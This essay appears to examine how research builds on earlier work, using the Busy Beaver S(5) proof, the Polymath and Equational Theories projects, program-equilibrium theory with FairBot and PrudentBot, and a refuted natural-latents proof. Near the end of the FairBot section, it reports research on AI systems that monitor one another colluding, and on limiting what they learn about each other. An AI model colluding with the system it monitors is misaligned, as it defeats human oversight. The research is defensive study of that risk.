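The people working on S(5) agreed completely about the question, but they had trouble building on earlier work because checking it took almost as much effort as redoing it. They also weren't used to collaborating. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes the years before 2022 as a competition in which people mostly worked alone and tried to beat one another's records. Nate Soares's explanation for why alignment researchers don't speed one another up is that they see the problem differently, which doesn't fit this case.

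### How the volunteers divided the work

Tristan Stérin, a graduate student in computer science, launched the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 after reading a survey of the busy beaver problem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The project's website had an explanation of the problem, pictures of what the machines did and a database of undecided machines. Anyone could download the database, write a program that recognized some kind of machine that never halts, and see how many machines it removed from the list. Everyone could follow the project's progress by the number of machines left.

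The volunteers called these programs deciders. Almost all the deciders in the final proof look for a set of situations that meets three conditions. The set includes the machine's starting position, it contains no situation in which the machine halts, and every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt. No decider works on every machine, so the skill is in writing deciders that settle large families of machines in a reasonable time.

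This work was easy to divide, since a proof about one machine rarely depends on a proof about another. Typically one person or a small group wrote a decider and posted it on the project's chat server. Contributors chose their own programming languages and produced more than 20 collections of code. By 2025 the server had about 1,300 members, of whom about 100 were active in a given month. About 400 people had written some 135,000 messages.

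Most contributors had no academic post and either worked in software or were students. Most had never met in person, and some were anonymous, which Blanchard and colleagues believe helped people feel at ease. Members had little need to work out together what to study, the part of research that suffered most in the study of remote teams, because academics had supplied the question. Radó posed it, and Aaronson formally conjectured the answer in 2020. But the volunteers built their own venue, and no employer or institute directed them, so decentralization deserves much of the credit.

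### From two rules to one machine-checked proof

At first, a decider had to pass two checks before the group accepted its results:

1. Another contributor had to reproduce the algorithm independently and get matching results.
2. Someone had to write a proof, in ordinary mathematical prose, that the method was correct.

The two checks guard against different mistakes. If two people program the same faulty method, they will get the same wrong answers, and only the written proof can reveal the problem. But a correct proof doesn't protect against a bug in the code, which a second version of the program would probably expose. The system's weakness was that every result needed a second volunteer willing to redo someone else's work.

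Some contributors wanted more certainty than this and began using proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Nathan Fenner verified some deciders this way in 2022, and Maja Kądziołka soon began verifying others in the proof assistant Coq. No decider could settle the last 13 machines, and Kądziołka and Jason Yuen wrote individual Coq proofs for 12 of them. But the group generally thought it impractical to make Coq generate and check the whole list of machines, and expected to keep relying on a database that Coq had not verified.

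In spring 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys surprised them by releasing a Coq proof that did all of it. The first version left 82 machines undecided, the next left one, and the third left none. The proof had more than 27,000 lines, not counting the parts mxdys took from Kądziołka's project. At first it took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop. The proof made the database and the two original checks obsolete.

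Readers who trust Coq can check this proof without trusting mxdys or knowing who mxdys is. They need to read only a 121-line file, which defines a Turing machine and states the theorem, to make sure the theorem is stated correctly. Outside Coq experts reviewed the statement and confirmed that it was correct. In July 2026 volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, and the AI model Claude did much of the work, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). The translation follows the same argument, so it is not a new proof, but it makes it very unlikely that the result depends on a bug in Coq.

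One person, mxdys, wrote the final proof, but the announcement, Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, credits more than ten others whose work mxdys used or improved. Blanchard and colleagues report that the proof incorporated almost everything the group had done. In the clearest example, a contributor called savask worked out how one method in Georgiev's undocumented program functioned, Fenner developed a new version of it, and mxdys used that version in Coq. This method settled more than 99.87 percent of the machines that do not fall into simple loops. The result therefore clearly passes the test of whether others built on earlier work.

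It is harder to say how much time collaboration saved. The group solved in two years a problem that individuals had failed to solve in the previous thirty, but it had faster computers, better proof assistants and Georgiev's methods to start from. mxdys also introduced many new ideas, without which even an ordinary written proof would have been much more complicated. mxdys probably needed the group's earlier work, and the group would probably have taken considerably longer without mxdys.

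### What the collaboration cost

Some motivated newcomers could read everything the group had done and choose where to start, but many others said they felt overwhelmed. The discussion went on day and night, mostly in chat, where important results could be hard to find.

The project therefore needed what Blanchard and colleagues call research maintainers, who kept track of what the group knew, much as open-source maintainers look after a project's code. The project had no director, and the announcement names five people who did this part of a director's job. It also lists four of them as key contributors to the proof, so the organizing fell largely on people whose research time was valuable.

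### The Polymath projects

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had started a similar experiment in 2009, the Polymath projects, in which anyone could help solve a research problem by commenting on a blog. Gowers did not originally want people to split the problem into separate tasks. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes guidelines meant to produce results through a rapid exchange of informal ideas. *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) notes that the rules also discouraged people from working alone for long without reporting back. The first project produced an outline of a new proof of an important theorem in about six weeks.

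The eighth Polymath project did end up dividing its work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. To lower that figure, the participants split into five groups, each improving one part of the argument and passing its result to the next. Within a few months they had reached 4,680. Several participants wrote in Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, that they found the work addictive because a few minutes of thought could produce a new record.

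Then James Maynard, who had deliberately stayed away from the project, lowered the figure to 600 with a simpler method that did not need the hardest part of Zhang's argument. Terence Tao, who led the Polymath project, had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard joined the others, and together they lowered the figure to 246. The group was very good at improving a known argument, but the largest single improvement after its first few months came from one person working alone who changed the approach. This supports Soares's emphasis on individual vision, although Maynard's later collaboration shows that people can work together once someone has found a good approach.

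Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five projects that led to published papers, each with between 57 and 199 contributors. In four of them, the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts, but people who posted only occasionally sometimes introduced ideas that changed the direction of the discussion. Doubling the number of participants was associated with roughly 2.8 times as many posts. However, the number of posts doesn't measure progress, and a study of successful projects can't explain why others failed.

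Several Polymath projects stalled when their first ideas ran into obstacles that nobody could get past, and participants gradually lost interest. Because the discussions were public, others could still build on them, and at least one outside paper used ideas from a stalled project.

The projects also had no easy way to check a long proof. The eighth project's first paper was 163 pages long, and not every participant understood all of it. Emmanuel Kowalski checked it line by line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees later found a few more. Kowalski credited Tao's guidance for the small number of mistakes, and warned that a similar paper by loosely organized authors could have serious errors.

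### The Equational Theories Project

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, shortly after the Busy Beaver result, and built it around a proof assistant from the start. Participants studied the 4,694 simplest algebraic laws, such as x · y = y · x, which means that the order of two things doesn't matter. For each ordered pair of different laws, they asked whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That made 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

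More than 50 people contributed. They claimed tasks from a public list, and an automatic system prevented two people from claiming the same one. Lean then checked each proof before it went into the shared collection. Many of the informal proofs had contained significant errors. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants answered all 22 million questions by April 2025.

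Computers did most of this work. They disproved 96 percent of the false implications by trying every possible operation on sets of up to four elements. Automated theorem provers proved most of the true ones. Only about two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months. The participants also considered the same questions for finite sets, but could not settle one implication and its mirror image.

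The project was less independent than the Busy Beaver Challenge, since only 7 of its 34 authors listed themselves as unaffiliated. It also depended heavily on maintainers, whose role Bolan and colleagues compare to that of senior scientists running a large experiment. It had too few maintainers at the beginning, and although every proof was checked, the group developed a piece of theory without realizing that Lean's standard library already contained it.

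### What happened with six states

The Busy Beaver volunteers' success depended heavily on the problem, as their later work on S(6) shows. They kept the same tools and many of the same people, but in June 2024 mxdys found a six-state machine, named Antihydra, whose behavior corresponds to a simple sequence starting at 8. An even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd x by (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine halts only if the sequence at some point contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

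A rough estimate puts the chance that Antihydra halts at less than one in 10^224,000,000, so almost nobody expects it to. But nobody knows how to prove that it won't, because the question closely resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem in number theory. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists S(6) as unsolved. Blanchard and colleagues know of about a dozen other six-state machines that look similarly hard, and they consider it lucky that no five-state machine was this hard.

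The network is still making progress. Volunteers settled 65 six-state machines in August 2026, which brought the number still undecided below 1,000, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August. The pace rose again in September, largely because people used AI solvers more. Outside researchers have also begun using the remaining machines to test whether AI can make mathematical discoveries on its own, as in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026). But settling 99.9 percent of the machines would not prove the value of S(6) if the rest required a new idea in number theory.

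### Which of these conditions alignment has

The most important condition was a fixed question. Radó's definition of S(5) didn't change in sixty years, so people who had never met could work toward the same answer. Bolan and colleagues likewise list a clear goal with a definite end first among the things that helped their project. Conceptual alignment problems by definition lack a fixed question, so two researchers can both do excellent work on what it means for a system to have a goal and still answer different questions.

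The S(5) problem could also be split into independent parts. If one decider had been wrong, the volunteers would have needed to recheck only the machines it had settled. In conceptual work, the parts often depend on the same definitions. If ten people prove theorems from one definition of a goal, and that definition turns out to cover thermostats but not chess programs, all ten theorems may become irrelevant. Researchers can divide up the work on a theory once they agree on its definitions, but reaching that agreement is usually the hard part.

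The group could accept a proof from an anonymous stranger because checking it was easy and certain. Alignment researchers can check claims this way too when they state them precisely enough, and they have already used a proof assistant on a disputed theorem. For S(5), though, reviewers could read 121 lines and agree that they described the right problem, while alignment researchers would argue about whether the equivalent lines did.

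Conceptual alignment also has no equivalent of the database's falling count of undecided machines. Volunteers could use that count to see which contributions had helped, without relying on anyone's opinion, although such a count can mislead people about how much work remains because the easy cases are solved first. An alignment researcher who posts a new framework on a forum gets votes and comments instead, which may show only that other members like it.

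## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code: from forum posts to published theorems

In 2009 a few people on LessWrong were arguing about whether two perfectly rational agents should trust each other. This was a vaguer starting point than that of the Busy Beaver volunteers, who inherited a question that had not changed in sixty years. The LessWrong group turned their argument into a question about computer programs and answered it with a theorem, which other researchers were still extending in 2026. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the early work, counts it among the clearer examples of theoretical progress from research on safe AI. MIRI had a stake in that judgment, but the posts, drafts and papers are public, so anyone can trace how each author built on earlier work.

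### A prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point than cooperating. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

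Now suppose each player writes a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code before choosing. The programs play only once, so neither can punish the other later. A program that always cooperates is still easy to exploit, but a program can now base its choice on how the other would respond to it.

The simplest solution is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 points each. Anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither author gains by switching. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004.

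This cooperation is fragile because it depends on a program's text and not on what the program does. If one author adds a comment or renames a variable, two programs that behave identically will defect against each other. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard independently proposed CliqueBot in the 1980s. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

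A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

### From a vague rule to a precise puzzle

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a rule for such games: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out in the LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (April 2009) that an opponent would like to fake this disposition. Each side therefore has to use resources to check the other, and if checking takes more than cooperation would gain, they can't cooperate. Dai asked how agents could prove to each other what code they run. The best suggestion so far, which was resource-intensive, was for an agent to let both sides supervise the construction of a new machine running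 the agreed code, then hand over its resources to that machine and shut down.

*Reformalizing PD*, another early forum post, set this difficulty aside and assumed that programs could see each other's real code. Its author suggested that programs begin with a shared block of code and cooperate with any program that begins the same way. A reader showed that adding the block had a downside, which the post had denied, and the author corrected the post. Another reader noted that an extra code comment inside the block would still prevent cooperation, and suggested that programs analyze one another's behavior and prove things about it. This approach eventually worked, but nobody in the discussion knew how to carry it out.

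In August 2009 Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which treats a decision as a mathematical fact about what a program outputs. If another program always gives the same output as yours, your choice determines its choice too, even if its code is different. Forum members could now discuss cooperation between programs that weren't exact copies of each other.

Vladimir Slepnev, whom MIRI's history describes as a Google engineer in Zurich, supplied the missing step in 2010. He counts as independent because nobody employed him to do this research. In *AI cooperation in practice*, he described two programs that each search all proofs up to an enormous length and cooperate if they find one showing that both will make the same choice. Slepnev thought the programs would cooperate even if they used different proof systems, but he had studied the relevant logic for only four days and warned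 that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete.

Readers checked the argument in the comments. One asked whether it might need proofs longer than the limit allowed. Another worked through how a program could refer to its own code and concluded that the steps looked right. The votes were less reliable than the comments. One commenter complained that readers were upvoting criticisms that showed no understanding of logic, while correct replies got few or no upvotes. The scores later mostly improved.

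### Why two FairBots cooperate

Later papers use a slightly simpler program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when the opponent will too.

FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent. The answer follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

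Take Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and write □P for "PA can prove P". Löb's theorem is that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

One might expect PA to trust its own proofs and so to prove □P → P for every P. According to the theorem, it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA can prove □P → P. It can then also carry out these steps:

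1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L means. PA can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of P, so □L → □P.
2. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
3. But □L → P is L itself, so PA has now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and step 2 gives P.

Now take two FairBots by different programmers. Let A mean "the first cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Slepnev with the result and give this proof:

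1. The second FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the first does, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. If both A and B are provable, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

A proof that both cooperate therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate. PA can prove step 1 from the two programs' code, so their texts don't have to match.

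The same argument doesn't work for defection, because a FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation. To prove that it will defect, PA would have to prove that no such proof exists. If PA were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including cooperation, so proving that no such proof exists would require PA to prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that PA can't do this if it is consistent.

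### Missed literature and an unfinished paper

Around 2012 Slepnev discovered by accident that academics had been studying programs that read each other's code since at least 2004. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia*, he listed Tennenholtz's paper and two later ones. He had searched before but used the wrong keywords, and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc who searched at his request, had missed the papers too. One commenter thought that people learn the right keywords by joining a research group, which someone who studies alone can't easily do.

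The forum authors had therefore partly repeated existing work, including CliqueBot, for about three years. But their main result was new as far as Slepnev could tell. Academics had also been looking for something less fragile. Barasz and colleagues cite a 2011 attempt to find pairs of choices consistent with both programs' rules, but there were often several such pairs or none, so this method didn't determine what a program should do.

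In May 2012, Slepnev posted part of a draft paper on the forum's results, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, adding that he had "no clue about academic writing". A reader soon found gaps in his estimates of proof lengths, and Slepnev accepted two of the corrections. Others advised him to define his terms more carefully. Two years later, Barasz and colleagues still cited the draft as unpublished. The forum's members were good at criticizing the mathematics, but none of them was responsible for finishing the paper.

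### What the workshop added

MIRI (2013) scheduled a workshop in Berkeley for April 3 to 24, and the group that met there finished the work and produced the 2014 paper. Its six authors included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, whom Nate Soares later cited as researchers who had not helped each other's research programs. In the 2014 conference version, only two of the six listed MIRI as their address, while one listed the University of California, Berkeley, and three listed companies. A National Science Foundation grant partly supported LaVictoire.

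They wanted to fix a defect in FairBot, which cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. In the example above, FairBot gets 2 points by cooperating with CooperateBot when it could have had 3 by defecting. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a June 2013 forum post announcing the paper, LaVictoire argued that this matters because anything that doesn't predict your actions can act as a CooperateBot, even a rock that happens not to fall on you, and you shouldn't make concessions to it for that.

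LaVictoire had already posted a program that did most of what the group wanted, but it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. During the project, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software that calculated how two such programs would treat each other without searching through proofs. With its help the group found PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

1. The opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
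2. The opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that defects against everyone.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Same program, written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
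| CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot checks the first condition in PA and the second in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

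Barasz and colleagues also proved that a program of this type has to check how its opponent treats a third party, such as DefectBot. If it checks only how its opponent will treat it, it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Once it provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

The group failed to show that PrudentBot was the best possible program, or even to find a satisfactory definition of "best". Any program can meet an opponent that punishes it for an arbitrary reason. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot.

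### Programs with limited computing power

The argument so far assumes that FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs. A real program can only search proofs up to some length, say k symbols, and two such programs cooperate only if they can find the necessary proof within that limit. Raising k lets them search longer proofs, but it also changes their code and therefore the statement they need to prove.

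The argument still works for large k because writing a number takes few symbols. One million has only seven digits, so a proof about a program that searches up to a million symbols can be far shorter than a million symbols. Slepnev's 2012 draft already relied on this, and his reader objected, among other things, that he hadn't shown how quickly the proofs would grow. Barasz and colleagues noted that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but left the details to interested readers.

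Andrew Critch, whom they thanked for comments on drafts, worked out those details while at MIRI. He proved a version of Löb's theorem that covers a family of statements, one for each value of k, and used it to show that limited FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the proof in 2019, nine years after Slepnev's post. Review by a specialist journal is stronger evidence that the theorem is correct than approval from forum readers. A full-time research job probably helped more with this proof than with any earlier step.

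Critch later moved to Berkeley, where he, Michael Dennis and the computer scientist Stuart Russell treated the programs as simple models of institutions with published rules. In their 2022 paper, they call the limited FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting. A proof that both defect would cause both to defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. An institution that cooperates by default can therefore get less cooperation than one that demands proof.

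Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled that question and others from the same paper. Most of them work at ETH Zürich or EuroSafeAI, and none took part in the 2013 workshop. They also formalized the theory in the proof assistant Lean. Where a result depends on an unproved assumption about proof length, the Lean theorem includes that assumption.

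### Simulation and language models

Other researchers pursued the same goal without proofs. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. The random element stops two such programs from running each other forever. If the probability is 5 percent, it takes an average of 20 runs for one of them to cooperate outright, and then all the others copy it. A program that always defects can therefore exploit this one 5 percent of the time. *Reformalizing PD* had already used random numbers to prevent endless simulation, though Oesterheld may well have reached the idea separately.

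In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld examined whether programs that use different methods can cooperate, and found that FairBot and the simulating program can. If FairBot finds a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, so the simulating program cooperates whether or not it copies FairBot's move. By Löb's theorem, this implies that FairBot finds such a proof.

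People who enter tournaments tend to use cruder methods. In episode *49* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a particular string of text. This method is closer to the shared block of code from 2009 than to FairBot.

Language models have made larger experiments possible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models played repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, by writing Python programs that could read one another's code. The best models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about such programs, and the models wrote programs that analyzed their opponents' code and adapted to it. These experiments are weaker evidence that the forum's work accumulated, because Tennenholtz had already described the basic game and the experiments don't depend on Löb's theorem.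 The machine learning paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot, but only in an appendix, to illustrate program equilibrium.

### Whether the theory helps align AI systems

The theory accumulated unusually well. Slepnev made Yudkowsky's rule precise, the workshop group improved on Slepnev's program, Critch removed the need for unlimited computing power, and Duclaux and colleagues answered questions that Critch and his co-authors had left open. This is clear evidence that alignment theorists sometimes build on one another's work. But many of the people who use the theory still come from AI safety. For example, *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept to interest mathematicians in the field, which doesn't show that people outside the field need the theorem.

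One reason to think the theory has done little for alignment is that its assumptions are unrealistic. Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and acknowledged that even the limited programs might need impossibly long computations. In the comments on his 2010 post, Slepnev guessed that the necessary proof would be about 10,000 bits long, while another commenter estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search all proofs only up to about 500 bits. Better search methods could help, but today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can prove much about how they will behave in a negotiation. The theorem also doesn't answer Dai's original question of how an agent can show that the code it reveals is the code it runs.

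MIRI didn't expect advanced AI systems to work like FairBot either. In a 2016 reply to questions from Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of alignment research, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher defended logic as a tool for studying how a system can reason well when it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows, a problem any advanced system would face. That is a reasonable argument for starting with proofs, but it implies that the results are valuable only if similar ones hold for systems that reason in other ways.

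A later forum post, *Prediction based robust cooperation*, describes how MIRI's researchers switched from agents that prove things to agents that estimate probabilities. The switch partly solved the separate problem of how an agent can trust its own reasoning, but Löb's theorem no longer made the agents cooperate. The post sketches a replacement in which an agent cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to, though its author admits that the argument is loose.

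Duclaux and colleagues found a more direct application by treating cooperation as a danger. Some proposed safety methods rely on AI systems to criticize or monitor one another, and could fail if the systems collude. The researchers therefore studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, such as what someone might learn by questioning a model without seeing its parameters. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other, so developers might reduce collusion by limiting what a monitor and the system it watches can learn about each other. Nobody has yet shown that this works on deployed AI systems, but developers could test it on language models now, unlike the original theorem.

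## The natural latents theorem: a false proof, its refutation and a machine-checked replacement

The FairBot theorem turned out to be right, so its history is weak evidence of how well independent researchers catch serious mistakes. John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell made such a mistake in August 2025, when they published a false proof of a theorem that they expected to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. Two readers refuted the proof in October. In August 2026, Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof that he had produced with the help of language models.

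### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Anyone who gives an AI system instructions, or tries to interpret its internals, assumes that human concepts correspond to something inside it. But two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked what would guarantee that one model's concepts can be translated into the other's.

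Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X and Y. Each explains the connection between X and Y with a latent variable, which they don't observe directly. If X and Y are the detailed states of two distant parts of a container of gas, for example, Alice's latent might be the temperature, and Bob's might be something she has never thought of. Alice wants to be sure she can work out her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure of this exactly when her latent is natural.

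The definition of a natural latent uses two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. H(Λ|X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows X. I(X;Y|Λ) is how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Λ. A latent Λ is natural if it approximately meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: I(X;Y|Λ) is near zero. For someone who knows Λ, X reveals almost nothing more about Y.
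2. Redundancy: I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X) are both near zero. For someone who knows either X or Y, the other reveals almost nothing more about Λ.

This is the stochastic version. In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell introduced a deterministic version in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. It keeps the mediation condition but tightens the redundancy condition by requiring H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) to both be near zero. This means that either X or Y alone almost completely determines Λ.

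Suppose X and Y are strings of random bits. Their first k bits are the same, and the rest are independent. Let Λ be the k shared bits. Now suppose Alice flips a coin in private and adds the result to her latent. The table gives each quantity in bits.

| Quantity | Shared bits only | Shared bits and a private coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| What X reveals about Y if you know the latent | 0 | 0 |
| What X reveals about the latent if you know Y | 0 | 0 |
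| What Y reveals about the latent if you know X | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the latent if you know X | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the latent if you know Y | 0 | 1 |

The coin flip breaks only the deterministic conditions. Neither X nor Y gives any information about the coin, so neither adds anything to the other, and the stochastic conditions still hold. But Bob can't work out the result of a coin he never saw, so Alice needs the deterministic conditions for her guarantee.

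The proof of that guarantee is short when the errors are zero. Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between X and Y, so it must contain anything that can be worked out from X alone and also from Y alone. If Alice's latent meets that condition, she can work it out from Bob's. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either X or Y as his latent, since each accounts for the connection, and Alice would then have to work out hers from that variable alone.

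The guarantee also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell proved that someone who knows the coin's bias has an uncertainty of at most about twice that, or 0.12 bits.

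### The bounty

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find than deterministic ones, because a researcher can search a dataset for three variables where each accounts for the connection between the other two. If every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good, Wentworth and Lorell could look for stochastic latents and rely on the guarantees of deterministic ones.

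When all the errors are zero, this is true and easy to prove, because any part of the latent that X and Y don't both determine is noise, like the coin flip, and Alice can discard it. Small errors make the problem much harder. Suppose X and Y are each 500 rolls of the same biased die. The exact bias is approximately a stochastic natural latent, but its later decimal places can't be recovered from 500 rolls. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but makes mediation worse, because the first 500 rolls carry information about the discarded digits, which help predict the next 500. A proof has to show that a good compromise between the two always exists.

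Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the best deterministic latent's errors are at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's errors, with the same multiple for every X and Y. They wanted a small multiple, perhaps 2 or 3. On April 21, 2025, they offered $500 for a proof. In May they posted a related problem, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, and said they might divide the money among people who contributed important steps, or pay part of it for a counterexample. They hoped this would encourage people to share unfinished work.

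### The false proof

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of their time on the problem for four months and then thought they had solved it themselves. They closed the bounty on August 22 with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which gave the multiple as 9.

A reader suggested an example that makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose the temperature affects both whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Either observation tells you nearly everything that the other would about the temperature, but neither gives you the exact figure. One of the authors explained how the proof would handle this:

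1. Replace the real temperature with a random one, drawn from the temperatures that usually go with the mirror's current state. The new temperature depends only on the mirror, so one of the redundancy conditions now holds exactly.
2. Among the latents that do at least as well as this one on every condition, choose one that nobody could improve on one condition without making another worse.
3. Merge any values of that latent that make a foggy mirror equally likely. The result is roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror" or "not cold enough", which you can read off the mirror.

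The first step depended on another result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was supposed to show that drawing a new latent in this way increases the errors by only a bounded factor. Wentworth and Lorell measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Unlike ordinary distance, the KL divergence from A to C can be far larger than the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C, so small errors don't necessarily add up to a small total.

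They tried to get around this by making the latent carry no information most of the time, which shrank every error by the same factor and left the ratios between errors unchanged. They then replaced KL divergence with an approximation that does behave like a distance, assuming that the approximation becomes accurate as the errors shrink.

The assumption was wrong. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.2z and another gives it 0.1z, where z is the shrinking factor. As z approaches zero, so does the difference between the two probabilities, but the first is still twice the second. The approximation is accurate only if that ratio approaches 1, so in this example the approximation stays about 11 percent too low, however small z is. If the ratio were 1,000, the approximation would give less than a third of the true value.

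### How two readers found the flaw

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty in a project with Dovetail, a small research group that studies the theory of agents. Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project began, so Harwood and Gillen decided to study it and try to lower the multiple. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) report that they found the fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work and then spent several days confirming it.

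Gillen and Harwood had gone through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They noticed the problem only because they also tested the result numerically and found a counterexample, which one of them spent a full day trying to explain as a bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples before publishing and had attributed them to numerical error. This was a reasonable guess, since nearly all the probability was on one outcome and computers round off very small numbers. Gillen and Harwood ruled it out by redoing the calculation with software that can keep as many digits as necessary. That software turned out to have a bug of its own, and they later switched to another program.

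Other readers hadn't caught the mistake in about eight weeks. The August post received 127 points, congratulations and some good questions. One reader called it a sign that the research could still make progress on its core ideas, after a long run of results that had seemed minor. A reader of the supporting result was suspicious of the shrinking trick, saying it "feels like magic", but accepted everything else.

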